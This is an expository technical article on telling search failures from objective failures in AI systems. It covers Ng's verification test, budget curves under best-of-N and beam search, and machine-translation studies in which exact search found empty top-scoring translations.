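# Varying inference-time compute to tell search failures from objective failures

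## Search, scoring and two kinds of failure

Many AI systems find answers by search. A scoring function gives each possible answer a number, and a search procedure looks for an answer with a high number. When such a system gets something wrong, the search may have stopped before it reached a good answer, or the scoring function may have scored a bad answer above a good one. One way to find out which happened is to vary inference-time compute, the computation a system uses to answer a question rather than to train. The experimenter lets the search run longer without changing the model or the scoring function, and observes how the failure changes. The vocabulary for this comes largely from speech recognition and machine translation, where engineers encountered the problem before large language models made it a general one.

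In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineers, Andrew Ng (2018) calls the combination of a learned score and an approximate search a very common "design pattern" in AI, and illustrates it with a speech recogniser. Given an audio clip A, a model scores any English sentence S by estimating P(S | A), the probability that the speaker said S. The system should return the sentence with the highest score. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000 to the power N sentences of N words, which is far too many to score, so engineers use an approximate search. A common choice is beam search, which builds the sentence from left to right and keeps only the K best partial sentences at each step, where K is called the beam width. Beam search is fast, but it can discard the opening words of the sentence it should return.

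Suppose the clip records someone saying "I love machine learning" and the system returns "I love robots". This is a search failure if the scoring function gives the correct sentence a higher score than the output, but the search did not find it. It is an objective failure if the output scores at least as high as the correct sentence. It is called an objective failure because the score does not match the true objective, which is what the people judging the system want.

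Buying a plane ticket can go wrong in the same ways. A traveller who compares the full cost of each trip but checks only two airlines may miss a cheaper third, which is a search failure. Another traveller checks every airline but sorts by advertised fare, which leaves out baggage charges, and pays more than necessary. This is an objective failure. A few more minutes of searching would have helped the first traveller but not the second, who might have found an even lower fare with even higher charges.

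Translation researchers distinguish search errors from model errors. In *Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg (2019) defines a search error as the system's failure to find its highest-scoring translation, and a model error as the model assigning a higher probability to a worse translation than to a better one. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) framed its experiments around whether to work on the search or the model. Many search errors would make a better search algorithm promising, while few would suggest that the problem lies in the model.

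Mistaking an objective failure for a search failure can do more than waste effort, because searching harder on a bad score sometimes makes the answers worse. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search over the reasoning steps of three language models of seven to eight billion parameters, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. They compared two scores: perplexity, computed from the probability the model gives to the text, and the score from a process reward model, a separate network trained to estimate whether each reasoning step is correct. With the process reward model, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy for all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. With perplexity, the same widening left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points. The evidence for the contrast between the scores is stronger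 than the evidence for the losses themselves, since the model that lost 5.4 points had a standard error of 3.4 points at the widest beam.

The cause of a failure also matters when reading benchmark results, because a low score at one small budget doesn't show whether a larger budget would raise it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on their five main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance (a token is a word or a piece of one). Scores on FrontierMath, which consists of expert-level mathematics problems, and TerminalBench, which consists of command-line tasks, kept rising well past the budgets normally used in published evaluations. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *More compute,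 more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours on a budget below 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

### The Optimization Verification test

For some systems, comparing scores directly can separate the two failures without extra search. Ng calls this the Optimization Verification test.

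1. Take an input for which the system gave a wrong output, o.
2. Find a reference answer, r, that people judge to be better, such as a human transcription.
3. Compute score(r) and score(o) with the system's own scoring function.
4. If score(r) > score(o), record a search failure. If score(r) ≤ score(o), record an objective failure.

A tie counts against the scoring function, since it has failed to put the correct answer strictly ahead.

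In his course slides, Ng applies the test to a French sentence, "Jane visite l'Afrique en septembre." A human translates it as "Jane visits Africa in September." The system's output is "Jane visited Africa last September." The engineer scores the human version by feeding it through the translation model and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test can come out either way. Suppose that after "Jane" the model gives "visited" a probability of 0.5 and "visits" 0.4, and that "Africa last September" has probability 0.2 after "Jane visited", while "Africa in September" has probability 0.6 after "Jane visits". The output then scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the human translation 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is a search failure, because a beam of width one discarded "visits" at the second word and never reached the higher total.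 A beam of width two could have kept "Jane visits". Now change the 0.6 to 0.2. The human translation scores 0.08, which is less than the output's 0.10, so widening the beam will not make the system choose it over the output, and the scoring function has to change.

Ng recommends repeating the comparison for every error in the development set, the examples that engineers set aside for tuning, and counting the results. If 95 per cent of the errors are objective failures, even a perfect search would remove only about 5 per cent of all errors. The reference answer has to be better than the system's, but it need not be the best possible. In Ng's last example, a computer-controlled helicopter lands less smoothly than a human pilot, and the engineer compares the reward (the score used in training) for the human's flight path with the reward for the computer's.

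Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, counted both kinds of failure for a speech recogniser paired with a second model that corrects its transcripts. Across four decoding methods and four sets of recordings, the true transcript outscored the system's output in fewer than 1 per cent of sentences. In 19 to 40 per cent of sentences, the model gave another transcript a higher probability than the true one. Consistent with these counts, when the correcting model worked alone, widening its beam from 1 to 64 lowered the word error rate on the harder test set only from 4.70 to 4.46 per cent. Picking the best transcript already in the wide beam would have lowered it to 1.95 per cent.

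Koch and colleagues point out that their count misses some search errors, because nobody knows the highest score any sentence could reach. The test compares only two answers, which limits what either result can show. When score(r) exceeds score(o), the search certainly missed something better than o by its own standard. But a third answer, worse than both, may score higher still, and a more thorough search would return that one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) reports that this happens in translation, where the highest-scoring translation is often an empty one. When a question has several good answers, the chosen reference may score below the output while another good answer, which nobody wrote down, scores above the output. The test then records an objective failure that a longer search might have fixed.

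### What the test needs

The comparison requires a reference answer and access to the score, and with a language model the engineer often has neither. People tend to ask a model questions because they don't know the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that there is no easy, objective way to check an answer when the task is open-ended writing or ambiguous advice. Even a mathematics problem with an answer key usually comes with only the final number, while the model outputs a page of reasoning that leads to a number. The engineer would need a full written solution to compare with the model's, and could infer little from the probability of that solution about the total probability of all the ways to reach the same result.

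Commercial providers also restrict access to the scores. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. According to the same thread, however, GPT-5.1 returned some logprobs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can compute these probabilities directly.

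Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tried a version of the comparison on chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, using a puzzle about two trains. To score the correct solution, they pasted it into the prompt, asked the model to rewrite or verify it, and recorded the probabilities of the output. This score differs from the solution's probability given the question alone, perhaps by a lot, because repeating a solution already in the prompt is easy. Ma and Liu found little sign that the models had missed a solution to which they assigned a higher probability, but the result is weak evidence because it rests on one puzzle and an altered score.

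The choice of score also matters. A speech recogniser looks for its most probable sentence, but a chatbot usually draws each token at random, with the more probable tokens coming up more often, so it is not trying to maximise the probability of its whole answer. That probability is not a good measure of quality either. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared it with correctness on six benchmarks, using eight ways of generating text and models of up to eight billion parameters. Across the different questions in a benchmark, answers with higher probability were more often right. Among several responses to the same question, which is the comparison Ng's test makes, the relation was often weak and could run in either direction.

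### Ways to spend more compute on an answer

Someone who cannot read a model's scores can often still change its search budget, the inference-time compute used to find a high-scoring answer, and judge the answers it returns. Most ways of using this compute need something to rank the candidate answers. A reward model is a neural network trained on human ratings or known correct answers to predict how good a response is. An outcome reward model scores complete solutions, while a process reward model, like the one Dalal and colleagues used, scores individual steps. A verifier accepts or rejects a candidate. A test suite can do this for a program, a proof checker for a proof, and a second language model acting as judge for almost anything. Many authors also call a reward model a verifier.

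In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N independent answers to the same question and the system returns the one with the highest score. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer and needs no separate judge. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) treats it as best-of-N with the vote count as the score. The system can generate the samples in parallel because they are independent, and *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that the waiting time therefore grows only modestly with N.

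**Beam search and tree search** score partial answers and spend the remaining compute on the most promising ones, whereas best-of-N scores only complete answers. For reasoning problems, beam search usually works with whole steps instead of single words. The model writes several continuations of each partial solution, a process reward model scores them, and the best few are kept for the next round. Tree search is more flexible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as proposing a step, verifying the partial progress, branching and pruning. Some tree search algorithms can also return to a branch they had left. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) warns that noisy scores can cause this kind of search to concentrate on one narrow region.

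In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more tokens give it room to try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Users can often set the length indirectly. For example, OpenAI offers a reasoning-effort setting with levels that include none, minimal, low, medium and high. Researchers have also lengthened the chain by inserting the word "wait" where a model would have stopped, so that it continues. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't need a separate scoring function to rank the steps, so it is harder to say what, if anything, a longer chain is searching for.

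## What changing the search budget can show

The budget test varies only the search budget and keeps the model, the prompt and the scoring function fixed. The experimenter grades the outputs at each budget against something other than the score, such as an answer key, and plots the failure rate against the budget to get a budget curve. Since the scoring function always ranks the possible answers in the same order, a larger budget should move the output towards the answer with the highest score. Failures should go away if that answer is good and persist if it is bad. Best-of-N is the cleanest case, because adding samples can never lower the highest score in the pool. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a Monte Carlo search, which uses random sampling, for an output with a high reward.

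The experimenter has to set the search budget rather than just observe how much of it the system uses. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents set in Korean contexts, reports that for most models failed attempts used more web searches than successful ones. The paper points out that this doesn't show the limit of ten searches was high enough, because hard questions may need more searches. When the limit was raised to twenty and everything else stayed the same, accuracy fell by 1.0 per cent for one model and rose by 4.0 per cent for another.

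In the simplest cases, the way failures change as the search budget grows indicates their cause. Failures that vanish were search failures. Failures that level off above zero are objective failures, because the search has found the highest-scoring answer and that answer is wrong. Failures that become more common also suggest a problem with the objective, since a stronger search is replacing good answers with worse ones that score higher. A single curve can also change direction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possibilities for the true reward as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

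Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computed two of these curves exactly for a model with five possible outputs. With a score that overrated two rare, poor outputs, best-of-N raised the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10 at larger N. With a score whose largest error was on the most common output, the true reward fell from the start. The model and the true values were the same in both cases, so the curves differed in shape only because of where the score was wrong.

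### The objective gap and the search gap

Let V(y) be the value of an answer y under the true objective. Write y∗ for the truly best answer, ŷ for the answer with the highest score, and y_N for the answer the system returns with budget N. Adding and subtracting V(ŷ) splits the shortfall of the output into two parts:

V(y∗) − V(y_N) = [V(y∗) − V(ŷ)] + [V(ŷ) − V(y_N)]

The objective gap, V(y∗) − V(ŷ), is the value the system would lose even with a perfect search. It cannot be negative, because no answer is better than y∗, and it does not depend on N. The search gap, V(ŷ) − V(y_N), is the difference in value from stopping before the search finds ŷ. When the search is random, V(y_N) is the average over many runs. Only the search gap changes with the budget, so it accounts for every rise and fall in a budget curve. The objective gap is visible only in the level where the curve settles once the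 system reliably returns ŷ.

The search gap can be negative, because the search optimizes the score, which differs from V. For example, a traveller who sorts flights by advertised fare may do better by checking two airlines than by checking them all, if the lowest fare carries the highest extra charges. The negative search gap then cancels part of the objective gap, so a weak search makes a bad objective look better than it is. As the budget grows, the search gap rises towards zero and the objective's failures appear.

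Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a trained model's error in a similar way. One part, which they call optimization error, is the change in expected error on new data from stopping training before it has found the best fit to the training examples. This part can also be negative, because a looser fit sometimes does better on new data.

Another way to divide failures defines the search share so that it cannot be negative. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of a sequence of actions. A planner searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal. The paper defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same model, cost function and budget, and counts all other failures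 as search error. Replacing the standard planner with one better matched to how the models were trained cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. By this definition, at least 55 per cent of the original failures were search errors, with a lower 95 per cent confidence limit of 38 per cent.

A larger budget would not necessarily have removed that 55 per cent of the failures. Their search error includes cases where the planner found a plan that the model overrated, and more searching of the same kind might find more such plans. In the decomposition above, those cases belong to the objective gap if the overrated plan also has the best score overall.

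### Two questions under best-of-N

Two invented questions illustrate the gaps. On the trap question, the model gives answer A with probability 0.70, B with probability 0.29 and C with probability 0.01. The scoring function gives them 1, 2 and 3 points, and only B is correct. The system returns B if at least one of the N samples is B and none is C. The probability that no sample is C is 0.99^N. That includes the case where every sample is A, which has probability 0.70^N, so the probability of success is 0.99^N − 0.70^N.

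On the long-shot question, the correct answer has probability 0.01 and the highest score. The system succeeds if that answer appears at least once in N samples, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.99^N.

| Samples (N) | Trap question | Long-shot question | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.096 | 0.486 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.500 |

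Let V be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the trap question, ŷ is C, a wrong answer, so the objective gap is 1. At ten samples, the search gap is −0.876, which cancels most of the objective gap. On the long-shot question, the objective gap is zero, and the search gap shrinks from 0.99 at one sample to 0.007 at 500.

The trap question's success rate triples by ten samples, where it peaks, and declines from eleven on. An experimenter who stops at ten sees only the rise, and so mistakes the question for a search failure that more samples would solve and a far better candidate for extra compute than the long-shot question. C wins whenever it appears, but it is too rare to appear in most sets of ten. An experimenter would need 299 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

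Between 10 and 500 samples, the system goes from usually solving the trap question to almost never solving it, and from rarely solving the long-shot question to almost always solving it. The average of the two success rates hides both changes because the 0.99^N terms cancel, leaving (1 − 0.70^N)/2, which climbs to 0.5 and stays there. Someone who saw only this curve would probably conclude that the system solves one question and cannot solve the other, and that nothing changes after the first ten samples or so.

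### When the simple reading fails

The simple reading of a budget curve depends on six assumptions. Two of them do not hold for the invented questions, namely that the range of budgets is wide enough and that the experimenter reads a separate curve for each question.

A short range can mislead because the start and end of a best-of-N curve have different causes, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy whenever a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. On the trap question, the correct answer scores higher in 70 of 71 cases because the wrong answer is nearly always A. With many samples, only the highest scores matter, and among those C outscores B. Yano and colleagues used several current reward models to score 10,000 answers per problem,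 on problems from four mathematics and programming benchmarks. As N grew, accuracy often rose slowly, levelled off or fell, even though the chance that the pool held a correct answer kept rising quickly.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to rank a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. With their six-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They suggested that larger pools were more likely to contain wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Their usual evaluations used 100 solutions, which captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. The results up to 100 gave no reason to expect a decline.

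Measuring accuracy across a wide range of search budgets takes many samples. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the typical benchmark curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by ten samples, so it is tempting to stop there. On a benchmark of 100 questions, 6,400 generated answers are enough for an unbiased estimate of accuracy at every budget up to 64. Estimating the whole curve to within about three points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 192,000 answers with a standard design and took 79,133 with the paper's more efficient method. Some of this sampling is unavoidable, because an answer too rare to have appeared so far may still outscore all the others and decide the result at the largest budgets. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) adds that for a single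 prompt it may be impossible to know at what N extra samples begin to do harm.

Averages also hide differences between questions. Sarkar and Baichoo tested an eight-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems and found that average accuracy rose smoothly, while accuracy on individual questions ranged from 0 to 1. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a world model to choose among clips of recorded demonstrations for a simulated robot arm. With 30 clips to choose from, the model's choices solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 45 per cent for clips picked at random. Adding clips raised the success rate from 47 to 63 per cent on the tasks where the model ranked the clips best, but lowered it from 42 to 32 per cent on the tasks where it ranked them worst. Jia and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact, and some of the contrast comes from grouping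 tasks by how well the model ranked the clips.

The other four assumptions concern the set-up of the experiment.

1. **Added compute is added search.** The planners that Yin and colleagues tested may plan up to three times per task. On two navigation tasks, the standard planner's failures fell from 179 in 600 episodes after one round to 33 after three. But each round starts from a new observation of where the robot has ended up, so the extra compute also brings in new information. An agent that makes more web searches gains information in the same way. Longer reasoning raises a similar doubt, because each new step depends on what the model has already written.

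2. **The model and the score stay the same at every budget.** Wahi separates selection by a fixed evaluator from cases in which people revise the evaluator as the system improves. A budget curve that spans such a revision mixes the effects of two scores. A judge that compares candidates with one another can also rank them differently when there are more of them. Even compressing the model to save money counts as a change. When Jia and colleagues stored a world model's predictor at six-bit precision, the share of its failures that came from the score rose from 22 to 80 per cent on 32 tasks.

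3. **The model can propose the good answer.** If no affordable budget produces it, the curve is flat, just as it is for many objective failures. Wahi notes that a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, yet many texts remain out of practical reach. If the correct answer to the long-shot question had a probability of one in a million, 500 samples would find it only about once in 2,000 tries. The curve would look flat although the scoring function ranked the right answer first.

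4. **The outside judge is accurate.** The true objective is an idealisation, and in practice tests or expert reviewers stand in for it. The danger is greatest when the judge makes the same mistakes as the score. On the trap question, a judge who wrongly accepted C would record a success rate of 97 per cent at ten samples and nearly 100 per cent from then on, and an objective failure would look like a search failure that more compute had cured.

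### Compared with scoring a reference answer

Ng's test and the budget test answer different questions, as the trap question illustrates. With B as the reference, Ng's test labels an output of A a search failure and an output of C an objective failure. At one sample, 70 of every 71 wrong outputs are A, so an engineer would record search failures almost every time and decide to search harder, which is the right decision up to ten samples. At ten samples, about 77 per cent of the wrong outputs are C, so Ng's test would reveal the bad score while the success rate is at its peak and the budget curve does not yet show a problem. Each label applies to one output at one budget, since the same question can fail for different reasons at different budgets.

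*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) applied the same comparison to a model that solves symbolic mathematics problems with beam search. In 91.6 per cent of the failures on one validation set, the correct solution scored below the beam's top candidate. In 65.2 per cent, it scored below all ten candidates in a beam of ten, so a better search for the ten highest-scoring candidates would still have missed it. These figures may overstate the share of objective failures because the comparison used only one reference solution per problem, and an equivalent form might have scored higher.

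Jia and colleagues used both methods on the same planners. They took tasks with a known solution and checked whether the planner's cost function gave that solution a lower cost than every candidate the planner had tried. On PushT, where a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block, the known solution had the lowest cost in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and in 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, it never did. They then quadrupled the number of candidates per round.

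| Tasks | World model | Solved, standard search | Solved, search four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

The success counts alone would be weak evidence. JEPA-WM gained more from the larger search on Metaworld, where the failures came from the score, than on PushT, although a gain from 27 to 34 successes could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The predicted costs distinguish the environments better. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, so it was optimizing its objective more successfully. But the change in predicted cost had almost no correlation with the change in how close the robot actually came to the goal (−0.10 for DINO-WM and −0.02 for JEPA-WM). On PushT, the correlations were 0.51 and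 0.24. The difference between the environments was statistically clear only for DINO-WM.

When the scores are available, plotting both the output's score and its success rate against the search budget can help identify the type of failure. If the score keeps rising while the success rate stays flat, the search is finding answers that score higher but are no better, which points to the objective. If both stay flat, the search may have found the highest-scoring answer or may be stuck, and the curves alone can't show which.

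## Machine translation, where exact search exposed a faulty score

Machine translation researchers have raised the search budget to its limit to find the translation that the scoring function ranks first. The score is the probability the model assigns to a translation, including the probability of the symbol that ends the sentence, and the budget is the beam width. A wider beam usually finds a more probable translation, so wider beams should give better translations if more probable translations tend to be better.

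In the statistical systems that preceded neural networks, wider beams generally improved translation quality, with diminishing returns. But Koehn and Knowles found in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that the quality of neural translations peaked at beam widths of 30 to 50 in almost all their tests and then dropped. Yang, Huang and Ma put the usual turning point lower, at 5 or 10, in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), which gave the effect its name.

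In a typical example, a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, translates English news into German. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, peaks at a beam width of 10 and then declines steadily. As the beam widens further, the probability of the output keeps rising, but the translations become too short. This suggests that the problem is the objective, probability, rather than the search.

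Some of the bad outputs that wide beams find are copies of the source sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott and colleagues, 2018) measured how often an English–French system copied the English instead of translating it. The share rose from 2.6 per cent at width 1 to 3.5 per cent at width 20. Once a partial copy enters the beam, it soon scores higher than the real translations.

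### Searching to the limit

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne found the highest-scoring translation of every sentence in a test set. Nobody could score every possible translation, so they used a search that can safely skip most of them.

1. Run beam search and record the probability of its output as the score to beat.
2. Build translations token by token, following each path to its end before starting another, and try the end symbol first at every point.
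3. Abandon any partial translation whose probability falls below the score to beat. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number less than one, so no continuation can recover.
4. Whenever a complete translation beats the record, make its probability the new score to beat. When no paths remain, the record holder is the highest-scoring translation.

They applied this to 2,169 English sentences and a Transformer that translated into German, and counted how often each search missed the highest-scoring translation.

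| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty, containing only the end symbol. No translation scores higher than the one an exact search returns, so every bad translation it returns is an objective failure rather than a search failure.

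The problem grew with sentence length, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens the best-scoring translation was empty. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose the model gives the end symbol a probability of 0.001 as the first token, so the empty translation scores 0.001. If every token of a good translation has probability 0.7, a translation of ten tokens scores 0.7^10, or about 0.028, which is higher than the empty translation's score. A translation of 20 tokens scores 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, which is lower.

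Search with a narrow beam doesn't make this comparison. At the first step, ten or more words will usually be more likely than the end symbol, so a beam of width 10 discards the empty translation long before the good one's probability falls below 0.001. A beam of width 1,000 would always keep the empty translation, because fewer than 1,000 rival partial translations can each have a probability above 0.001.

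Search errors therefore prevented worse translations. Beam search of width 10 never returned an empty translation, so in about nine out of ten of its search errors, the translation it missed was empty. Finding that translation would have made the output worse, so these errors are an extreme case of a negative search gap and not search failures in the sense defined earlier.

An ordinary budget curve would barely have shown how bad the score was. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search ten times slower but reduced search errors only from 57.7 to 53.6 per cent, so even the widest beam was still far from exact search. Other networks had the same fault. In three other systems, the best-scoring translation was empty for between 25.8 per cent of sentences, in a larger and better Transformer, and 47.7 per cent.

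### Repairing the score for length

Forbidding empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring ones were still only about 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens. They compared scores with and without normalisation on only 48.3 per cent of the test set to keep the running time manageable.

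| Search | BLEU, raw probability | BLEU, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Both columns use the same model and differ only in the score. Normalisation removes the collapse and brings the translations to roughly the right length. But the curve is flat, so exact search with the normalised score does no better than a narrow beam with that score, and slightly worse than a narrow beam with the raw probability. Fixing the errors that remain under exact search requires a better score rather than more compute.

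Another experiment on these sentences restricted exact search to translations of a set length. BLEU stayed at 37.0 when they had to be the same length as the beam search translation, and rose to 37.9 when they had to be the same length as the human one. This suggests that beam search lost almost no translation quality at a given length, and that raw probability was a faulty score mainly when comparing translations of different lengths.

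Training data may explain part of this bias. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) traces most of the damage from wide beams to translations that stop early, leaving only the beginning of a longer candidate. Training sets with a disproportionate number of short sentences made the damage considerably worse.

### Other attempts to separate the errors

Two years before the exact search, Niehues and colleagues studied the question by having one system choose from another's candidates. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, a German–English model chose the most probable translation, first from 50 candidates from its own beam search and then from 50 from a stronger system. On telephone conversations, using the stronger system's candidates raised the model's BLEU score from 34.63 to 35.94.

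The borrowed list helped mainly because it left out bad translations that the model scored highly. The probabilities suggest that the model's own search had not failed to find higher-scoring translations, since its choice from the borrowed list had a higher probability than its original choice in only 2.5 per cent of cases, and a lower one in 90.7 per cent. The weaker model's own list also contained good translations, since the stronger system reached 38.35 when choosing from it.

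Niehues and colleagues concluded that existing search was sufficient and that improving the models was more promising. Their search-error rate of 2.5 per cent is far below the 57.7 per cent that exact search later revealed, but their method can detect a search error only if another beam search finds the missed translation, and beam searches of ordinary width seldom propose an empty one. Both studies still found that the score was the main problem.

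Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) objected in *Digging Errors in NMT* that the single highest-scoring translation is too little evidence to judge a model by. They extended exact search to return the top ten translations, and compared the model's ranking with that of COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings of translation quality. The model ranked its top ten hardly better than chance, but it did clearly better than chance on translations sampled at random from its own distribution. Probability therefore carries some information about quality across typical translations, but much less among the few most probable ones, which are the ones a more thorough search finds.

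The same experiments showed that the share of empty translations is a poor measure of how good a score is. On an English–German benchmark, adding machine-generated translations to the training data cut that share from 64.7 to 0.9 per cent, but BLEU under ordinary beam search rose only from 27.2 to 28.1, and Yan and colleagues still found serious errors in the ranking.

### Whether to look for the most probable output

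These studies treat a bad top-ranked translation as a defect of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that much of the fault lies in searching for the single most probable output, called the mode. (MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the usual name for this method.) A sentence can have many acceptable translations that split the probability between them. Suppose 1,000 good translations have a probability of 0.0009 each and the empty translation has 0.001. A random draw from this model is good at least 90 per cent of the time, but exact search returns the empty translation.

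Their measurements suggest that real models are somewhat like this. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence, and on German and English news the distinct translations covered only 7 to 9 per cent of the total probability on average. Most sentences had no empty translations among the 1,000, and the rest had 1.2 on average. The random translations were also fairly similar to human ones in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced shorter output.

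In place of the mode, Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that picks the candidate most similar to the model's other translations. Given S random translations y₁, …, y_S and a similarity measure u, it returns the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

An empty translation resembles almost nothing else in the sample, so it scores badly regardless of its probability. If u counts only exact matches, the rule reduces to looking for the mode, which is a strict goal because a paraphrase gets no credit.

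With 30 samples per sentence, the results were mixed. On test sets for Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, the method averaged 26.0 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, against 24.3 for beam search. On German it scored 34.4 against 37.1. The method also used METEOR as its own similarity measure, which probably raised its scores. The experiment supports the claim that the model's distribution contains useful information that the mode misses, but it doesn't show that the new rule was already better in general.

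The empty translations are objective failures on either account, but the two accounts differ on what to repair. If Eikema and Aziz are right, a model that works badly as a scoring function can still work well as a proposal distribution, so engineers can replace the score without retraining the model.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. In one example, a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, but a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good abstract then has probability (1 − ε)/2^100 and each bad output has ε/10, so the bad outputs are more probable unless ε is below about 7.9 × 10^−30. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, each good translation is more probable than any bad output as long as ε is below one third. A tiny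 amount of repetitive noise can therefore determine the mode of an open-ended task while almost never appearing in a random sample.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on language models of seven billion parameters, with 1,000 prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of prompts with LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, and for 16 and 7.7 per cent with two versions trained to answer users. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, as the argument predicts. When they fixed the output length for a translation model, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant, provided the length was sufficient. They had enough compute to do this only for outputs of up to 12 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long texts.

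### Decoding today

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) describes a narrow beam, of width 5, as usual in practice. Its authors translated English into 124 languages at widths from 1 to 7, and roughly half the languages did best at 7, so some search failures probably remain at small budgets. Translation quality may decline less with wider beams in systems built on large language models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) reports that wider beams increased the word overlap between such a system's translations and human ones, and barely changed their similarity in meaning.

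The strongest systems now usually use a different score to choose among candidate translations. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top entries in recent rounds of WMT, the field's annual competition, used such reranking either to produce translations or to build training data. The main methods are minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation, in which a separate network rates each candidate without seeing a human translation. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes research on the first method as mostly aimed at reducing the computation it needs or improving its output.

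A new score needs its own test at different search budgets. Chen and colleagues compared choosing among 512 candidates with a procedure that stops generating once the best score settles. With quality estimation as the score and one specialised translation model, using all 512 candidates gave a higher average score than stopping early (0.837 against 0.829) but less character-level overlap with human translations (47.7 against 48.8). A language model acting as judge also rated the results worse. With a general-purpose model, using all 512 again reduced the overlap, but the judge and two neural quality measures gave the results higher ratings. Whether the extra search helped therefore depended on the translation model and on the measure used as a proxy for the true objective.

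## Telling missing candidates from wrong selection

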